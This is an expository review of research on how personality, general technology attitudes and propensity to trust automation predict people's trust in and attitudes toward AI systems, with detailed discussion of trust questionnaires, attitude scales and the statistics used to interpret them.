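# Personality, general technology attitudes and trust in automation as predictors of attitudes toward AI and autonomous systems

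## Traits, trust and attitudes: the terms and the statistics

People respond differently to artificial intelligence (AI) and other systems that act with some independence, such as self-driving cars, domestic robots, decision aids and chatbots. Some take up a new system at once, some refuse it, and some use it but watch it closely. Psychologists and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked whether these differences follow from stable traits: personality, a general liking for technology, or a general readiness to trust machines. A simpler explanation is that people may respond mainly to their beliefs about the system itself, especially how useful and how dangerous they think it is. The harder question is whether a trait still helps predict a person's response once those beliefs are known.

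### Traits, attitudes, trust and reliance

A trait, or disposition, is a fairly stable tendency that a person shows across many situations. The Big Five, the most widely used model of personality, describes people by how high or low they score on five broad traits.

- Openness: curiosity, imagination and a taste for new ideas and experiences.
- Conscientiousness: self-control, planning and respect for rules and duties.
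- Extraversion: sociability, energy and assertiveness.
- Agreeableness: consideration for others as against hostility, including a readiness to trust other people.
- Neuroticism: a tendency to feel anxious, tense or sad, with emotional stability at the opposite end.

None of the Big Five traits specifically concerns machines, so researchers have added narrower traits that do. Propensity to trust automation is a person's general tendency to trust automated systems before knowing a particular one. Technology readiness is a tendency to adopt and use new technology, and affinity for technology is a tendency to seek out and enjoy working with technical systems.

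*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a study of people meeting a household robot, distinguishes attitudes from traits. An attitude is an evaluation of some object, and new information can change it fairly easily, whereas a trait is a way of responding that has no particular object. The paper also distinguishes both from states, which are temporary. For example, someone who is not generally anxious may feel tense as a robot rolls toward them.

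An AI attitude, then, is a person's overall favourable or unfavourable evaluation of AI. Perceived risk and perceived benefit are narrower: they are judgements of how harmful and how useful a given application would be, and valence is the overall positive or negative rating the person gives that application. These measures run from the person in general down to a single act:

| Measure | What it concerns | Example |
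|---|---|---|
| Big Five trait | The person in general | "I worry about many things." |
| Propensity to trust automation | Automated systems in general | "Most automatic systems do their job well." |
| AI attitude | AI in general | "AI is good for society." |
| Perceived risk and benefit | One application | "A driverless taxi could injure me." |
| Trust in automation | One system, with something at stake | "I would let this taxi drive me home." |
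| Reliance | What the person does | The passenger gets in and leaves the controls alone. |

Researchers call a predictor distal if it is far from the outcome and proximal if it is close. If the outcome is whether someone rides in the taxi, neuroticism is a distal predictor and the judgement that this taxi is dangerous is a proximal one.

### What trust means

Research on trust in machines started from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. The trusting person expects the other to do something that matters, and accepts this vulnerability whether or not they can monitor or control the other.

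Vulnerability distinguishes trust from cooperation, predictability and reliance. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. He runs little risk, so his cooperation is poor evidence of trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but her staff do not trust her with bad news. Similarly, a nurse who follows a decision aid because the hospital requires it relies on the aid but may not trust it.

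Mayer and colleagues built a model on this definition in which trust depends on the trusting person's propensity to trust and on how they see the other's ability, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good) and integrity (keeping to principles the trusting person accepts). Mayer and colleagues had in mind two people at work, with a trusted party who seems to act by choice, so applying the definition to an autopilot extends it beyond the relationships they had in mind.

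In *Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They placed this attitude in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system lead to an attitude toward it, the attitude to an intention, and the intention to behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. The beliefs concern what the system does (its performance), how it works (its process) and why its designers built it (its purpose).

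Each link between trust, intention and behaviour can fail. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. For this reason, Lee and See objected to treating reliance as trust. A measure of behaviour reflects trust together with everything else that affects behaviour.

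The two definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or a willingness. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects them by proposing that a person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and that the result is trust as an intention. A parent might think well of a car's automatic steering and still decline to use it on an icy road with children in the back. Trust in automation, in the sense of willingness to rely on a particular system when something is at stake, results from this weighing. Researchers can ask about this willingness in a questionnaire without watching the person use the system.

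People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See described the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also described paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Researchers call the first kind of error misuse and the second disuse. Designers want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. A trait that predicts higher trust therefore does not necessarily predict better use.

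More recent models make the same distinctions. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, separate individual differences, perceptions of how trustworthy a system is, attitudes toward it, and behaviour. In their model, individual differences shape how a user processes the information a system provides, and trust is only one of the attitudes that lead to use.

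### Three layers of trust in automation

In a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) covered 127 studies in which people worked with an automated system to reach a goal. They sorted the variation in trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust, also called propensity to trust automation, is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, whatever the context or system. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker et al., 2023) lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it.

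Situational trust is specific to one moment. A driver may trust an automated car on a dry road in daylight and stop trusting it when it pulls out to overtake in the rain. This trust also depends on the driver's self-confidence at that moment.

Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the particular system. Miller and colleagues divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust exists before the first interaction and depends on things like the system's reputation and the person's existing knowledge. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as the system performs well or badly.

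These layers are hard to separate in a person. In the framework that Miller and colleagues adopt, the propensity to trust automation comes partly from personality and general technology attitudes and partly from the person's history with technology. Someone may score high on propensity because they have a trusting temperament or because they have used reliable technology for many years. If that score correlates with trust in a new robot, the correlation alone does not show whether temperament or experience is responsible.

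Mayer and colleagues observed that a person trusts other people to different degrees, even though that person's propensity to trust stays the same. A trait may therefore help to explain why two patients disagree about the same surgical robot, but it cannot by itself explain why one of them trusts a satnav and refuses the robot.

### Why general measures should predict specific responses weakly

Ajzen and Fishbein argued that a predictor and an outcome should match in specificity. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, gave the example of donating money to the Red Cross. To predict this, a researcher should ask about the intention to donate money to the Red Cross. The intention to donate money in general is too broad, and so is the intention to help the Red Cross, since a person can help without giving money. Armitage and Christian describe a common violation, using people's attitude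 to religion to predict whether they attend church. Unreliable questionnaires can also weaken a prediction, but even a perfectly reliable measure would predict poorly if its breadth were wrong.

A general attitude toward religion should predict a person's church attendance over a year better than it predicts attendance on one Sunday. Whether someone goes on a particular Sunday depends on illness, distance, the weather and who else is going, none of which has much to do with religious belief. Over a year, many such influences cancel out. By the same argument, openness should predict a person's attitude to AI as a whole better than it predicts whether that person accepts one recommendation from one chatbot.

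Researchers expected personality to matter for particular systems mostly because so many of the systems were new. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person's propensity to trust affects trust before any information about the other party is available. Lee and See, drawing on earlier work about trust between people, wrote that predisposition matters most when a situation is ambiguous and matters less as the relationship develops. A person who has never encountered a household robot has little else to base trust on. The same could be true of people answering survey questions about "AI" that don't specify which AI, because they must decide for themselves what they are judging.

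If this reasoning is right, traits should matter more before first use than after a month of use. It leaves open whether traits still matter once a person's judgements of the system are taken into account. On a strict reading of the sequence from beliefs to behaviour, a trait affects behaviour only through beliefs, so knowing the trait adds nothing once the beliefs are known. In Mayer and colleagues' model, however, two people who see the same ability, benevolence and integrity in a third may still trust that person to different degrees, because one of them is readier to trust. This propensity may also change how much weight those perceptions get. Both views allow a trait to correlate with trust, so a simple correlation cannot decide between them.

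### Reading the numbers

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. When r is negative, people who score higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other. The size of r is easier to interpret when both scores are expressed in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread around their average. If r = .20, people one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average on the outcome.

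Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much people differ on an outcome. R² is the share of that variance that a set of predictors accounts for, which does not mean that the predictors cause it. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, r, so a correlation of .20 accounts for 4% of the variance. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the outcome among people with identical trait scores would still be about 98% of its value in the whole population (the square root of .96).

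Percentages of variance are hard to picture, so it helps to count people. Suppose both scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and take everyone who is above the median on the trait, that is, in the upper half. The proportion of them who are also above the median on the outcome is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. For r = .20 this comes to .564, or about 56 people in 100, where an unrelated trait would give 50. For r = .50 it comes to 67. A correlation of .20 can matter to a company or a government dealing with millions of people. It is close to useless for guessing how one particular customer will react.

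When a study has several predictors, researchers usually report a standardised regression weight, β, for each. It gives the expected difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that predictor and are equal on all the others in the model. With only one predictor, β equals r. With two, the weight for the trait is

β = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

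where r₁ is the trait's correlation with the outcome, r₂ is the other predictor's correlation with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. Take some invented figures. Openness correlates .20 with valence, perceived benefit correlates .60 with valence, and openness correlates .25 with perceived benefit. The weight for openness is then (.20 − .15) / (1 − .0625), or about .05. Most of the apparent effect of openness has gone, although nobody has become less open. Curious people in this example see more benefit in the application, and the model now compares people who see equal benefit. To see whether the trait improves prediction overall, researchers look at incremental validity (ΔR²), the extra variance explained when a predictor joins those already in a model.

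By the same arithmetic, a distal predictor can correlate weakly with behavior even when every intermediate correlation is substantial. Suppose a trait correlates .40 with AI attitude, AI attitude correlates .50 with trust in a particular system, and trust correlates .50 with reliance. If each variable in this sequence depends only on the one before it, the trait's correlation with reliance is the product of the three, .40 × .50 × .50 = .10, and the trait accounts for only 1% of the variance in reliance.

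Scale validations test whether a questionnaire measures something consistently, and surveys can show which traits and attitudes go together. Path models test whether a proposed order of influence fits those correlations, but a good fit does not prove the order. Tests of added value can show whether a trait improves a prediction that already uses other measures. Experiments and records of use can show whether a trait predicts what people do. Meta-analyses estimate the average size of a relationship and how much it varies between studies.

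## How trust in automation is measured, and what the scales predict

Questionnaires are the usual way to measure trust in AI. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on the subject use them. A questionnaire about machines in general measures a trait, while one about a particular system measures how a person responds to that system. Researchers who confuse the two can find a correlation between a trait and trust where there is none.

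Even within one of these groups, studies define and measure trust differently. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 journal articles that measured trust in AI with more than one question. Thirteen started from Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and another thirteen gave no clear definition. Nearly all measured beliefs about qualities such as competence and reliability, but only 24 also covered more emotional aspects such as care and benevolence. Two studies that report correlations with "trust in AI" may therefore have measured rather different things.

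### The main scales

Four questionnaires recur in this research: the complacency-potential scale of Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), the Trust in Automation Scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), the propensity items of Merritt and colleagues (2013), and Körber's questionnaire (2019).

| Scale | Items | Example, paraphrased | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency-potential scale | 20 | Cash machines save people time. | A trait |
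| Merritt's items | 6 | I have a strong tendency to trust machines. | A trait |
| Jian scale | 12 | This system is dependable. | Trust in one system |
| Körber's questionnaire | 19 | I can rely on this system. Automated systems generally work well. | Both, in separate parts |

Complacency means failing to check on automation because one assumes that it is working. Singh and colleagues tried to measure a person's potential for complacency by asking for opinions about everyday automation. The cash-machine item comes from a review of complacency research by the American research organisation MITRE (2021). Singh and colleagues gave the items to 139 undergraduates, whose answers fell into five groups, concerning automation in general, confidence, reliance, trust and safety. A further 175 undergraduates answered in much the same way.

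One weakness of the scale is that a pilot can agree that cash machines save time and still watch the autopilot closely. A later revision therefore added items about monitoring. In an online test with 475 people, those who scored higher on these items were less complacent in a hypothetical situation (r = −.42). The items also improved the prediction of complacency beyond every other individual-difference measure in the study.

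Merritt's items are more direct, since people report how readily they trust machines. A technology-trust scale by McKnight and colleagues (2011) has a similar item, in which people rate whether they usually trust a technology until it gives them a reason not to. These items do not mention a particular machine.

Respondents to the Jian scale, by contrast, rate statements about a single system, such as that it is reliable, that it is deceptive, or that they are wary of it. The ratings run from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Researchers on trust in AI use this scale more than any other, but its development was weak. Jian and colleagues began with words that people linked to trust, grouped them by similarity, and turned them into statements. In the scale's 2025 entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, expert reviewers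 reported that they found no definition of trust in the original paper and no test of reliability or validity. They could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

Körber started from a definition close to that of Mayer and colleagues, wrote 57 items and then dropped 40. Most of the remaining items concern one system, such as whether it reacts unpredictably or whether the user could understand why things happened. Three concern automation in general and form a separate propensity subscale. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), he added two items after the analysis, so his published tests do not cover the full 19-item scale.

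### Mistaking trust in one system for a trait

The Jian scale measures trust in a particular system, so its scores can change with that system's performance. If people rate a delivery robot and it then drops a parcel, their scores will fall even if their general disposition to trust stays the same. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned people to read about a self-driving car that had performed either well or badly in the past. The average Jian score was 4.55 for the good car and 2.95 for the bad one. Because assignment was random, the difference came from the car's described performance rather than the readers' personalities.

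The opposite mistake is to average all 19 of Körber's items and call the result "trust in the system". The outcome then contains part of the predictor. Imagine that the three propensity items had no relationship at all with the other 16, and that the averages of the two sets varied equally from person to person. The total would still correlate with propensity at

3 / √(3² + 16²) = .18

This result would follow purely from the arithmetic of the scoring, but a researcher could report it as evidence that people who trust machines in general also trust this system more. Scoring the subscales separately, as Körber intended, avoids the problem.

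The timing of the questions also matters. Körber's questionnaire contains both "I trust the system" and "I rather trust a system than I mistrust it". Someone who has just ridden in an automated car may read "a system" as meaning that car. Even someone who reads the item carefully may report less trust in automation in general just after a near miss. Researchers who want a trait score should therefore collect it before people encounter the system, as McGrath and colleagues did.

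### Testing the Jian scale on AI

McGrath and colleagues ran four online studies with American participants. The first two had 270 people each. In the first, participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan, or a medical diagnosis app. They were told the system had performed well or badly in the past. The bad assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. The second study varied the system's integrity instead, and replaced the medical app with one for booking flights. The assistant with low integrity put companies that had paid at the top of its list without telling the customer.

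The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones, with average trust scores 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations apart, depending on the application. Its internal consistency was also high. Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as answers to different items agree more closely, was .94 in both studies.

Propensity to trust machines, measured with Merritt's items, had a more variable relationship with trust. Among all participants who read about the same application, the correlations ranged from .13 to .37. Among those who read that the system had performed well, they were higher, at .67 for the car, .41 for the assistant and .53 for the medical app. Among those who read that it had performed badly, they were .15, .13 and −.09, respectively.

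The low overall figures partly reflect the design, because half the participants read about a bad system, which lowered their trust whatever their propensity and added variance that no trait could explain. But neither this nor a lack of variation in the answers explains the gap between good and bad systems, at least for the medical app, where trust scores varied about as much in both groups. McGrath and colleagues suggest that after a failure another characteristic may matter more, such as whether a person expects automation to be perfect. A simpler interpretation is that people rely little on their general expectations after a clear failure. The integrity study fits neither explanation well, because for the booking app propensity correlated almost equally with trust in the honest version (.46) and the dishonest one (.45). With about 45 people in each group, these figures are imprecise. The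 95% confidence interval around .53 runs from about .28 to .71.

Readiness to trust other people poorly predicted trust in AI. In the first two studies, when the good and bad versions of each application were combined, it correlated significantly with the Jian score for only one application, the virtual assistant in the integrity study (.26).

#### Predicting the intention to rely on a system

Participants also rated statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". To predict this intention, McGrath and colleagues first entered age, gender and education, then the two propensities, then whether the person had read about a good or a bad system, and finally trust in that system. The third and fourth studies, with 182 and 180 people, followed the same plan for the virtual assistant alone. About half the participants in those two studies answered the full Jian scale, and the rest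 answered a three-item short form.

The table shows how much propensity to trust machines contributed when added to the model, and its weight once trust in the system was also included.

| Study and application | Trust scale | Variance added by propensity | Propensity's β after adding trust | R² of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, self-driving car | Full | .14 | −.01 | .77 |
| 1, virtual assistant | Full | .00 | −.13 | .73 |
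| 1, medical app | Full | .01 | −.04 | .88 |
| 2, self-driving car | Full | .05 | −.06 | .70 |
| 2, virtual assistant | Full | .09 | .01 | .74 |
| 2, booking app | Full | .07 | .00 | .80 |
| 3, virtual assistant | Full | .14 | −.09 | .80 |
| 3, virtual assistant | Short | .10 | .06 | .85 |
| 4, virtual assistant | Full | .03 | .07 | .76 |
| 4, virtual assistant | Short | .05 | .00 | .88 |

Propensity explained an additional 0 to 14 percentage points of variance, while reading about a good or a bad system explained an additional 19 to 60. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's effect, because the experimenters chose how bad to make the bad versions. Real competing products probably differ less.

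Propensity to trust had almost no remaining weight once the model included trust in the system. This fits the view that a trait affects outcomes only through judgements of the particular system, though propensity may still help to explain who comes to trust that system.

The weights are also near zero because the trust item overlaps heavily with intention. A person who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant is unlikely to say that they would ignore its recommendations. In the first two studies, that single item correlated between .81 and .92 with intention, which left very little for other predictors to explain. Judgements of risk and benefit overlap less with intention, so they would allow a fairer test of whether a trait adds anything.

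#### The three-item version

Twelve questions are too many to ask every few minutes while someone is working with a system. To shorten the scale, McGrath and colleagues looked for items that agreed closely with the rest and correlated strongly with intention. They kept three: whether the person is confident in the assistant, whether the assistant is reliable, and whether the person can trust it.

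The short form did at least as well as the long one. Its scores for good and bad assistants differed by about two standard deviations in both studies. In the study on performance, the short form added 23 percentage points to the prediction of intention and the full scale added 27. In the study on integrity, the short form added 37 and the full scale 19. Different people answered the two versions, around 90 each, so the gap in the integrity study may be partly due to chance.

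The selection method also favoured this result. McGrath and colleagues chose the three items partly because they correlated with intention, then judged them partly by how well they predicted intention. Testing the items on new people guards against having picked them because of chance correlations in the first samples, but they are still closer in meaning to "I would use this" than an item about deceptiveness is.

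All of these results concern intentions toward systems that people had only read about. McGrath and colleagues themselves call for tests with real behaviour.

### Is distrust just low trust?

Of the twelve items on the Jian scale, seven are positive and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive." Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust correlated at −.95 to −.96, and concluded that they formed a single dimension. If so, researchers can reverse the answers to the negative items and average all twelve.

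Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 Americans. Each person watched a video of an automated car and a video of a chatbot. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing. The failing chatbot's errors included the claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the Jian scale with "the AI" in place of "the system".

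The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of items reproduces the correlations between them. The fit was poor with all twelve items in one group and better with separate groups for trust and distrust, though still not good by every standard. The CFI rose from .887 to .952, which meets the recommended minimum of .95. The RMSEA, an index of error, fell from .157 to .103 but should be below .06.

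Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites. This figure overstates how closely they are related, because part of the correlation comes from the difference between the videos. A careful car raises trust and lowers distrust in nearly everyone who watches it. Subtracting that part, using the averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues report, leaves a correlation of about −.46 among people who watched the same video. This second figure is more useful for research on traits, which concerns disagreement about the same system.

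The trust and distrust scores also correlated differently with emotion. Feeling enthusiastic and alert correlated .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust. Feeling distressed correlated −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, each emotion would correlate about as strongly with one as with the other. A combined score could therefore hide an effect of personality, for instance if neuroticism raised distrust without affecting trust.

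Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust scores separately and never combine them. They argue that a person can trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust it to supply scientific references. But these are two different tasks, and someone who rated each one separately might not show a mixture of trust and distrust for either.

The main doubt concerns wording, because all the distrust items on the Jian scale are negative and all the trust items are positive. Some people misread negative statements or tend to agree with any statement, and either tendency can split a questionnaire's items into two groups even if it measures one thing. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think there are theoretical reasons to prefer two dimensions. Settling the question would require adding items that vary wording separately from content, such as "The system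 is not deceptive" and "The system is not dependable".

McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items and mention wording as a possible cause. The item about being wary of the system belonged partly to both groups. They still used a single total because its internal consistency was high. This is a weak argument, since two groups of items that correlate fairly well with each other will also produce a high alpha. It would be safer to score each group separately and check whether the conclusions change.

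### Propensity to trust machines and propensity to trust people

If the propensity to trust automation is a distinct trait, it should be more than a readiness to trust people or a by-product of general personality. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, tested this with 669 British adults. They collected 609 items from 52 existing trust questionnaires and found that many did not measure trust. After sorting and rating the rest and writing a few new ones, they had 47 items covering whether automated systems are competent, whether they are well-meaning, whether they have integrity, and whether the person is generally willing to take the risk of trusting. Each item also had a matching version about people, so that the two measures differed only in what was being trusted.

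When Scholz and colleagues asked participants afterwards, they considered about a third of the benevolence and integrity items unanswerable for machines in general. Yet their answers to these items followed the same pattern as their answers to the others. One general factor accounted for most of what the 47 items had in common, and the researchers cut the scale to 14 items, with a six-item version for quick use. They included both positive and negative statements and treated distrust as the low end of trust. They cite 2022 research by Alarcon and colleagues that did not support a separate distrust dimension for the propensity to trust. That leaves open whether distrust of a particular system is separate from trust in it.

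The propensity to trust people and the propensity to trust machines had a latent correlation of .45. Latent correlations exclude random error in the answers, so a correlation between simple averages would usually be lower. People who trust others more tend to trust machines more, but many people score high on one propensity and low on the other.

Personality was also more closely tied to trust in people than to trust in machines. Scholz and colleagues measured personality with HEXACO, a six-trait model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility, a tendency to be fair and sincere. People who scored higher on this trait trusted other people more, but they did not trust machines more. Agreeable and extraverted people trusted both more, though the link was stronger for trust in people. Affinity for technology was associated with higher trust in machines but had no significant relationship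 with trust in people.

In a later part of the study, participants watched short videos of two robots, rated how trustworthy they were, and said whether they would use them. Propensity to trust machines predicted these ratings better than propensity to trust people did. Participants also imagined a game in which they could send part of £10 to a stranger or to a robot. The amount would triple on the way, and the receiver could then send some of it back. Both propensities predicted the amount sent, and neither predicted it better for its own kind of partner, human or machine. Scholz and colleagues suspect that the imagined game was too unrealistic to reveal a difference.

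They then calculated how much propensity to trust machines added to predictions from other traits:

| Traits already in the model | Extra variance explained by propensity to trust machines |
|---|---|
| Propensity to trust people | 1–17% |
| Affinity for technology | 1–8% |
| All six HEXACO traits | 1–10% |
| Dark factor (seeking one's own gain at others' expense) | 3–21% |

The ranges cover the different outcomes. A short questionnaire about machines clearly adds information that a long personality test does not provide at the upper end of the ranges, but adds almost nothing at the lower end.

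These figures are limited in two ways. Participants rated the robots' trustworthiness on the twelve Jian items, so the predictor and one of the outcomes came from the same family of trust questionnaires. Propensity was also compared only with other traits. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, its contribution nearly vanished when people's judgement of the system itself was included. The two results are compatible, because propensity can predict people's opinion of a robot better than personality does and still add little once that opinion has been measured.

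The scale seems to measure something lasting. Participants who answered it again about a year later gave fairly similar answers, and Scholz and colleagues compare its stability to that of agreeableness.

### Does more specific wording predict better?

If a predictor should be as specific as its outcome, a question about "automated agents" should predict trust in a robot better than one about "technology". A 2018 experiment at Wright State University tested this with 55 participants. They completed the complacency-potential scale, a questionnaire about propensity to trust technology, and a copy of that questionnaire with "automated agent" in place of "technology". They then played an investment game as partners with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and the researchers used their bets to measure trusting behaviour.

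Only the reworded questionnaire predicted both how trustworthy people thought the robot was and how they bet. It was also more reliable than the generally worded questionnaires. The result agrees with the matching principle and is valuable because it includes behaviour, which most studies of these scales leave out.

Still, 55 people are very few for comparing questionnaires. In a sample that small, a simple correlation must reach about .27 to be statistically significant, and the confidence interval around a correlation of .30 runs from about .04 to .52. One questionnaire can just reach significance and another just miss it when the two hardly differ.

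Greater specificity also makes a scale less useful for studying traits. "Automated agent" is closer to NAO than "technology" is, and "humanoid robot" would be closer still. A question about NAO itself might predict best, but it would measure trust in one system rather than a general trait. Scholz and colleagues raise a related worry that narrow propensity scales may predict well in one field, such as healthcare robots, but be hard to interpret theoretically.

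### When two scales share a question

Similar wording can also make the link between trust and AI attitudes look stronger than it is. In Scharowski and colleagues' version of the Jian scale, people rate the statement "I can trust the AI". Questionnaires on AI attitudes may include a statement such as "I trust artificial intelligence". Most people will rate the two statements similarly, particularly if the study doesn't specify which AI they refer to. Part of the correlation between the scales then comes from asking the same question twice.

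A simple case shows how much this can matter. Take an attitude scale with five items and a trust scale with three. Suppose that everyone gives the same answer to the shared item, that all the other answers are unrelated to it and to each other, and that all the items vary equally. The two totals would then correlate at

1 / √(5 × 3) = .26

With a 12-item trust scale, the correlation would be .13, because the shared item makes up less of the total. The problem is therefore worse for short scales. Items within a real scale correlate with one another, so the exact figures will differ, but researchers can check the effect by removing the shared item and recalculating the correlation.

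The Jian scale overlaps with perceived risk in the same way. One item concerns whether the system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome, which is close to the definition of perceived risk. If a study finds that trust predicts acceptance of a self-driving car and perceived risk adds little to the prediction, this item may be part of the reason.

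## Surveys of the Big Five and attitudes toward AI

Most surveys of personality and AI measure attitudes toward AI in general, which broad traits such as openness should predict best. The relationships are still modest, and the surveys often seem to contradict each other. Some of the contradictions are real, while others come from how researchers score one popular questionnaire.

### The attitude scales

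*The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) describes a 20-item questionnaire. Twelve items are positive about AI ("Artificial Intelligence is exciting") and eight are negative ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister"). People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 5 and receive separate average scores for the positive and negative items. The GAAIS has Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Hungarian versions, among others.

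Schepman and Rodway reverse the scoring of the negative part, so someone who strongly agrees that AI is sinister scores 1 rather than 5. A high score therefore means that the person is less bothered by AI's faults, and "tolerance of AI's drawbacks" would be a clearer name for this part.

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), by Sindermann and colleagues, has only five items and gives separate scores for acceptance and fear of AI. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, criticise it as unreliable. They also argue that acceptance and fear are two ends of one spectrum, so their own questionnaire, the ATTARI-12, gives a single score. Its twelve items, half favourable to AI and half unfavourable, cover thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour. When 150 German students answered it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at .80.

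Researchers disagree about whether to measure attitudes toward AI with one score or two, much as they disagree about whether distrust is just low trust, and item wording complicates both questions. Among 490 Americans, a model in which all the ATTARI-12 items measured a single attitude fitted poorly (CFI = .85). The fit became good (.98) once Stein and colleagues allowed for the items' negative wording, which accounted for 21% of the variance that the items shared. Wording may also partly explain why the two parts of the GAAIS correlated at only .40 and .48 in two UK samples. Two scores are still safer for research on personality, because a combined score can hide a trait's effect on one part, as it can with trust and distrust.

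### The earlier surveys

Four surveys make up most of the earlier evidence. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (Park and Woo, 2022) reports a survey of 1,530 South Korean adults, which measured their positive and negative emotions toward AI and how far they thought it had social qualities and useful functions. Schepman and Rodway gave the GAAIS to 300 UK adults in July 2021. Stein and colleagues gave the ATTARI-12 to 298 Americans. Kaya and colleagues ran their survey in Turkey, and Talik (2025) summarises their results in *What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?*

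Nearly everyone expected open people to like AI, because it is new. In Turkey, more open people did have more positive attitudes. In the UK, openness had a weight of β = .10 on the positive part of the GAAIS (p = .072) and .05 on the negative part. In the US, its weight was .11 (p = .065). Both papers report openness as non-significant, but the weights of .10 and .11 are almost the same, and combining the two tests gives a p-value of about .01. That calculation uses the part of the GAAIS that openness predicted better, so it is only limited evidence. A small positive effect, which would often be non-significant in samples of 300, seems more likely than no effect.

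Agreeableness was the strongest personality predictor in the US (β = .29), and β was still .27 after Stein and colleagues added darker personality traits and belief in conspiracies to the model. They suggest that agreeable people tend to trust the developers of a technology they cannot inspect. In the UK, agreeable people were more tolerant of AI's drawbacks (β = .13) but no more positive about its benefits (β = −.01). The Turkish results look similar, with agreeableness the only Big Five trait linked to the negative part of the attitude scale. Agreeable Koreans saw more social qualities and useful functions in AI, but also reported more positive and more negative emotion toward it.

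The UK result for benefits probably understates the role of agreeableness. Schepman and Rodway used a Big Five questionnaire that includes trust in others as part of agreeableness, but their model also contained a separate scale of general trust in people. The agreeableness weight of −.01 therefore leaves out much of the contribution of trust.

The most surprising result was that UK introverts were more favourable than extraverts on both parts of the GAAIS (β = −.22 and −.21). No other Big Five trait had a larger weight on either part. In Korea, too, extraverts had more negative emotions toward AI and thought it less functional. Schepman and Rodway's explanation is that AI lets introverts get things done without dealing with people. One GAAIS item measures nearly the same thing, a preference for dealing with an AI system rather than a human in routine transactions. But that item belongs to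 the positive part, and the effect was about as large on the negative part, which has no similar item. In the US, extraversion did not matter (β = .07).

More conscientious people in the UK were more tolerant of AI's drawbacks (β = .18), but their view of its benefits hardly differed from other people's (β = .04). More conscientious Koreans had fewer negative emotions about AI and saw it as more functional but less social. In the US, the weight for conscientiousness was close to zero (−.01).

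Neuroticism did not significantly predict attitudes toward AI in either the UK or the US. In Korea, more neurotic people felt more negative emotions about AI but also credited it with more social qualities.

#### Narrower traits

Traits closer to the subject of AI predicted attitudes toward it at least as well as the Big Five did. Schepman and Rodway measured distrust of corporations with 13 items, such as one stating that greed drives them. People who distrusted corporations more saw fewer benefits in AI (β = −.16) and were less tolerant of its drawbacks (−.32). People who were more trusting of others in general saw more benefits (.16) but were not significantly more tolerant of the drawbacks (.07).

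The order in which they entered the predictors allows a rough comparison:

| Predictors, in order of entry | Variance added, positive part | Variance added, negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, education, computer expertise | .143 | .025 |
| Big Five | .045 | .099 |
| Corporate distrust and general trust | .052 | .099 |

The paper prints two of these figures as 0.45 and 0.52, but the decimal points must be misplaced, because the whole model explains only .241 of the variance. The two trust measures together added about as much as all five personality traits, even though they were entered last and could add only variance that the other predictors had not explained. However, some of the effect on the negative subscale comes from the content of its items. Two of the eight concern organisations using AI unethically and AI being used to spy on people, and anyone who distrusts corporations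 will tend to agree with both.

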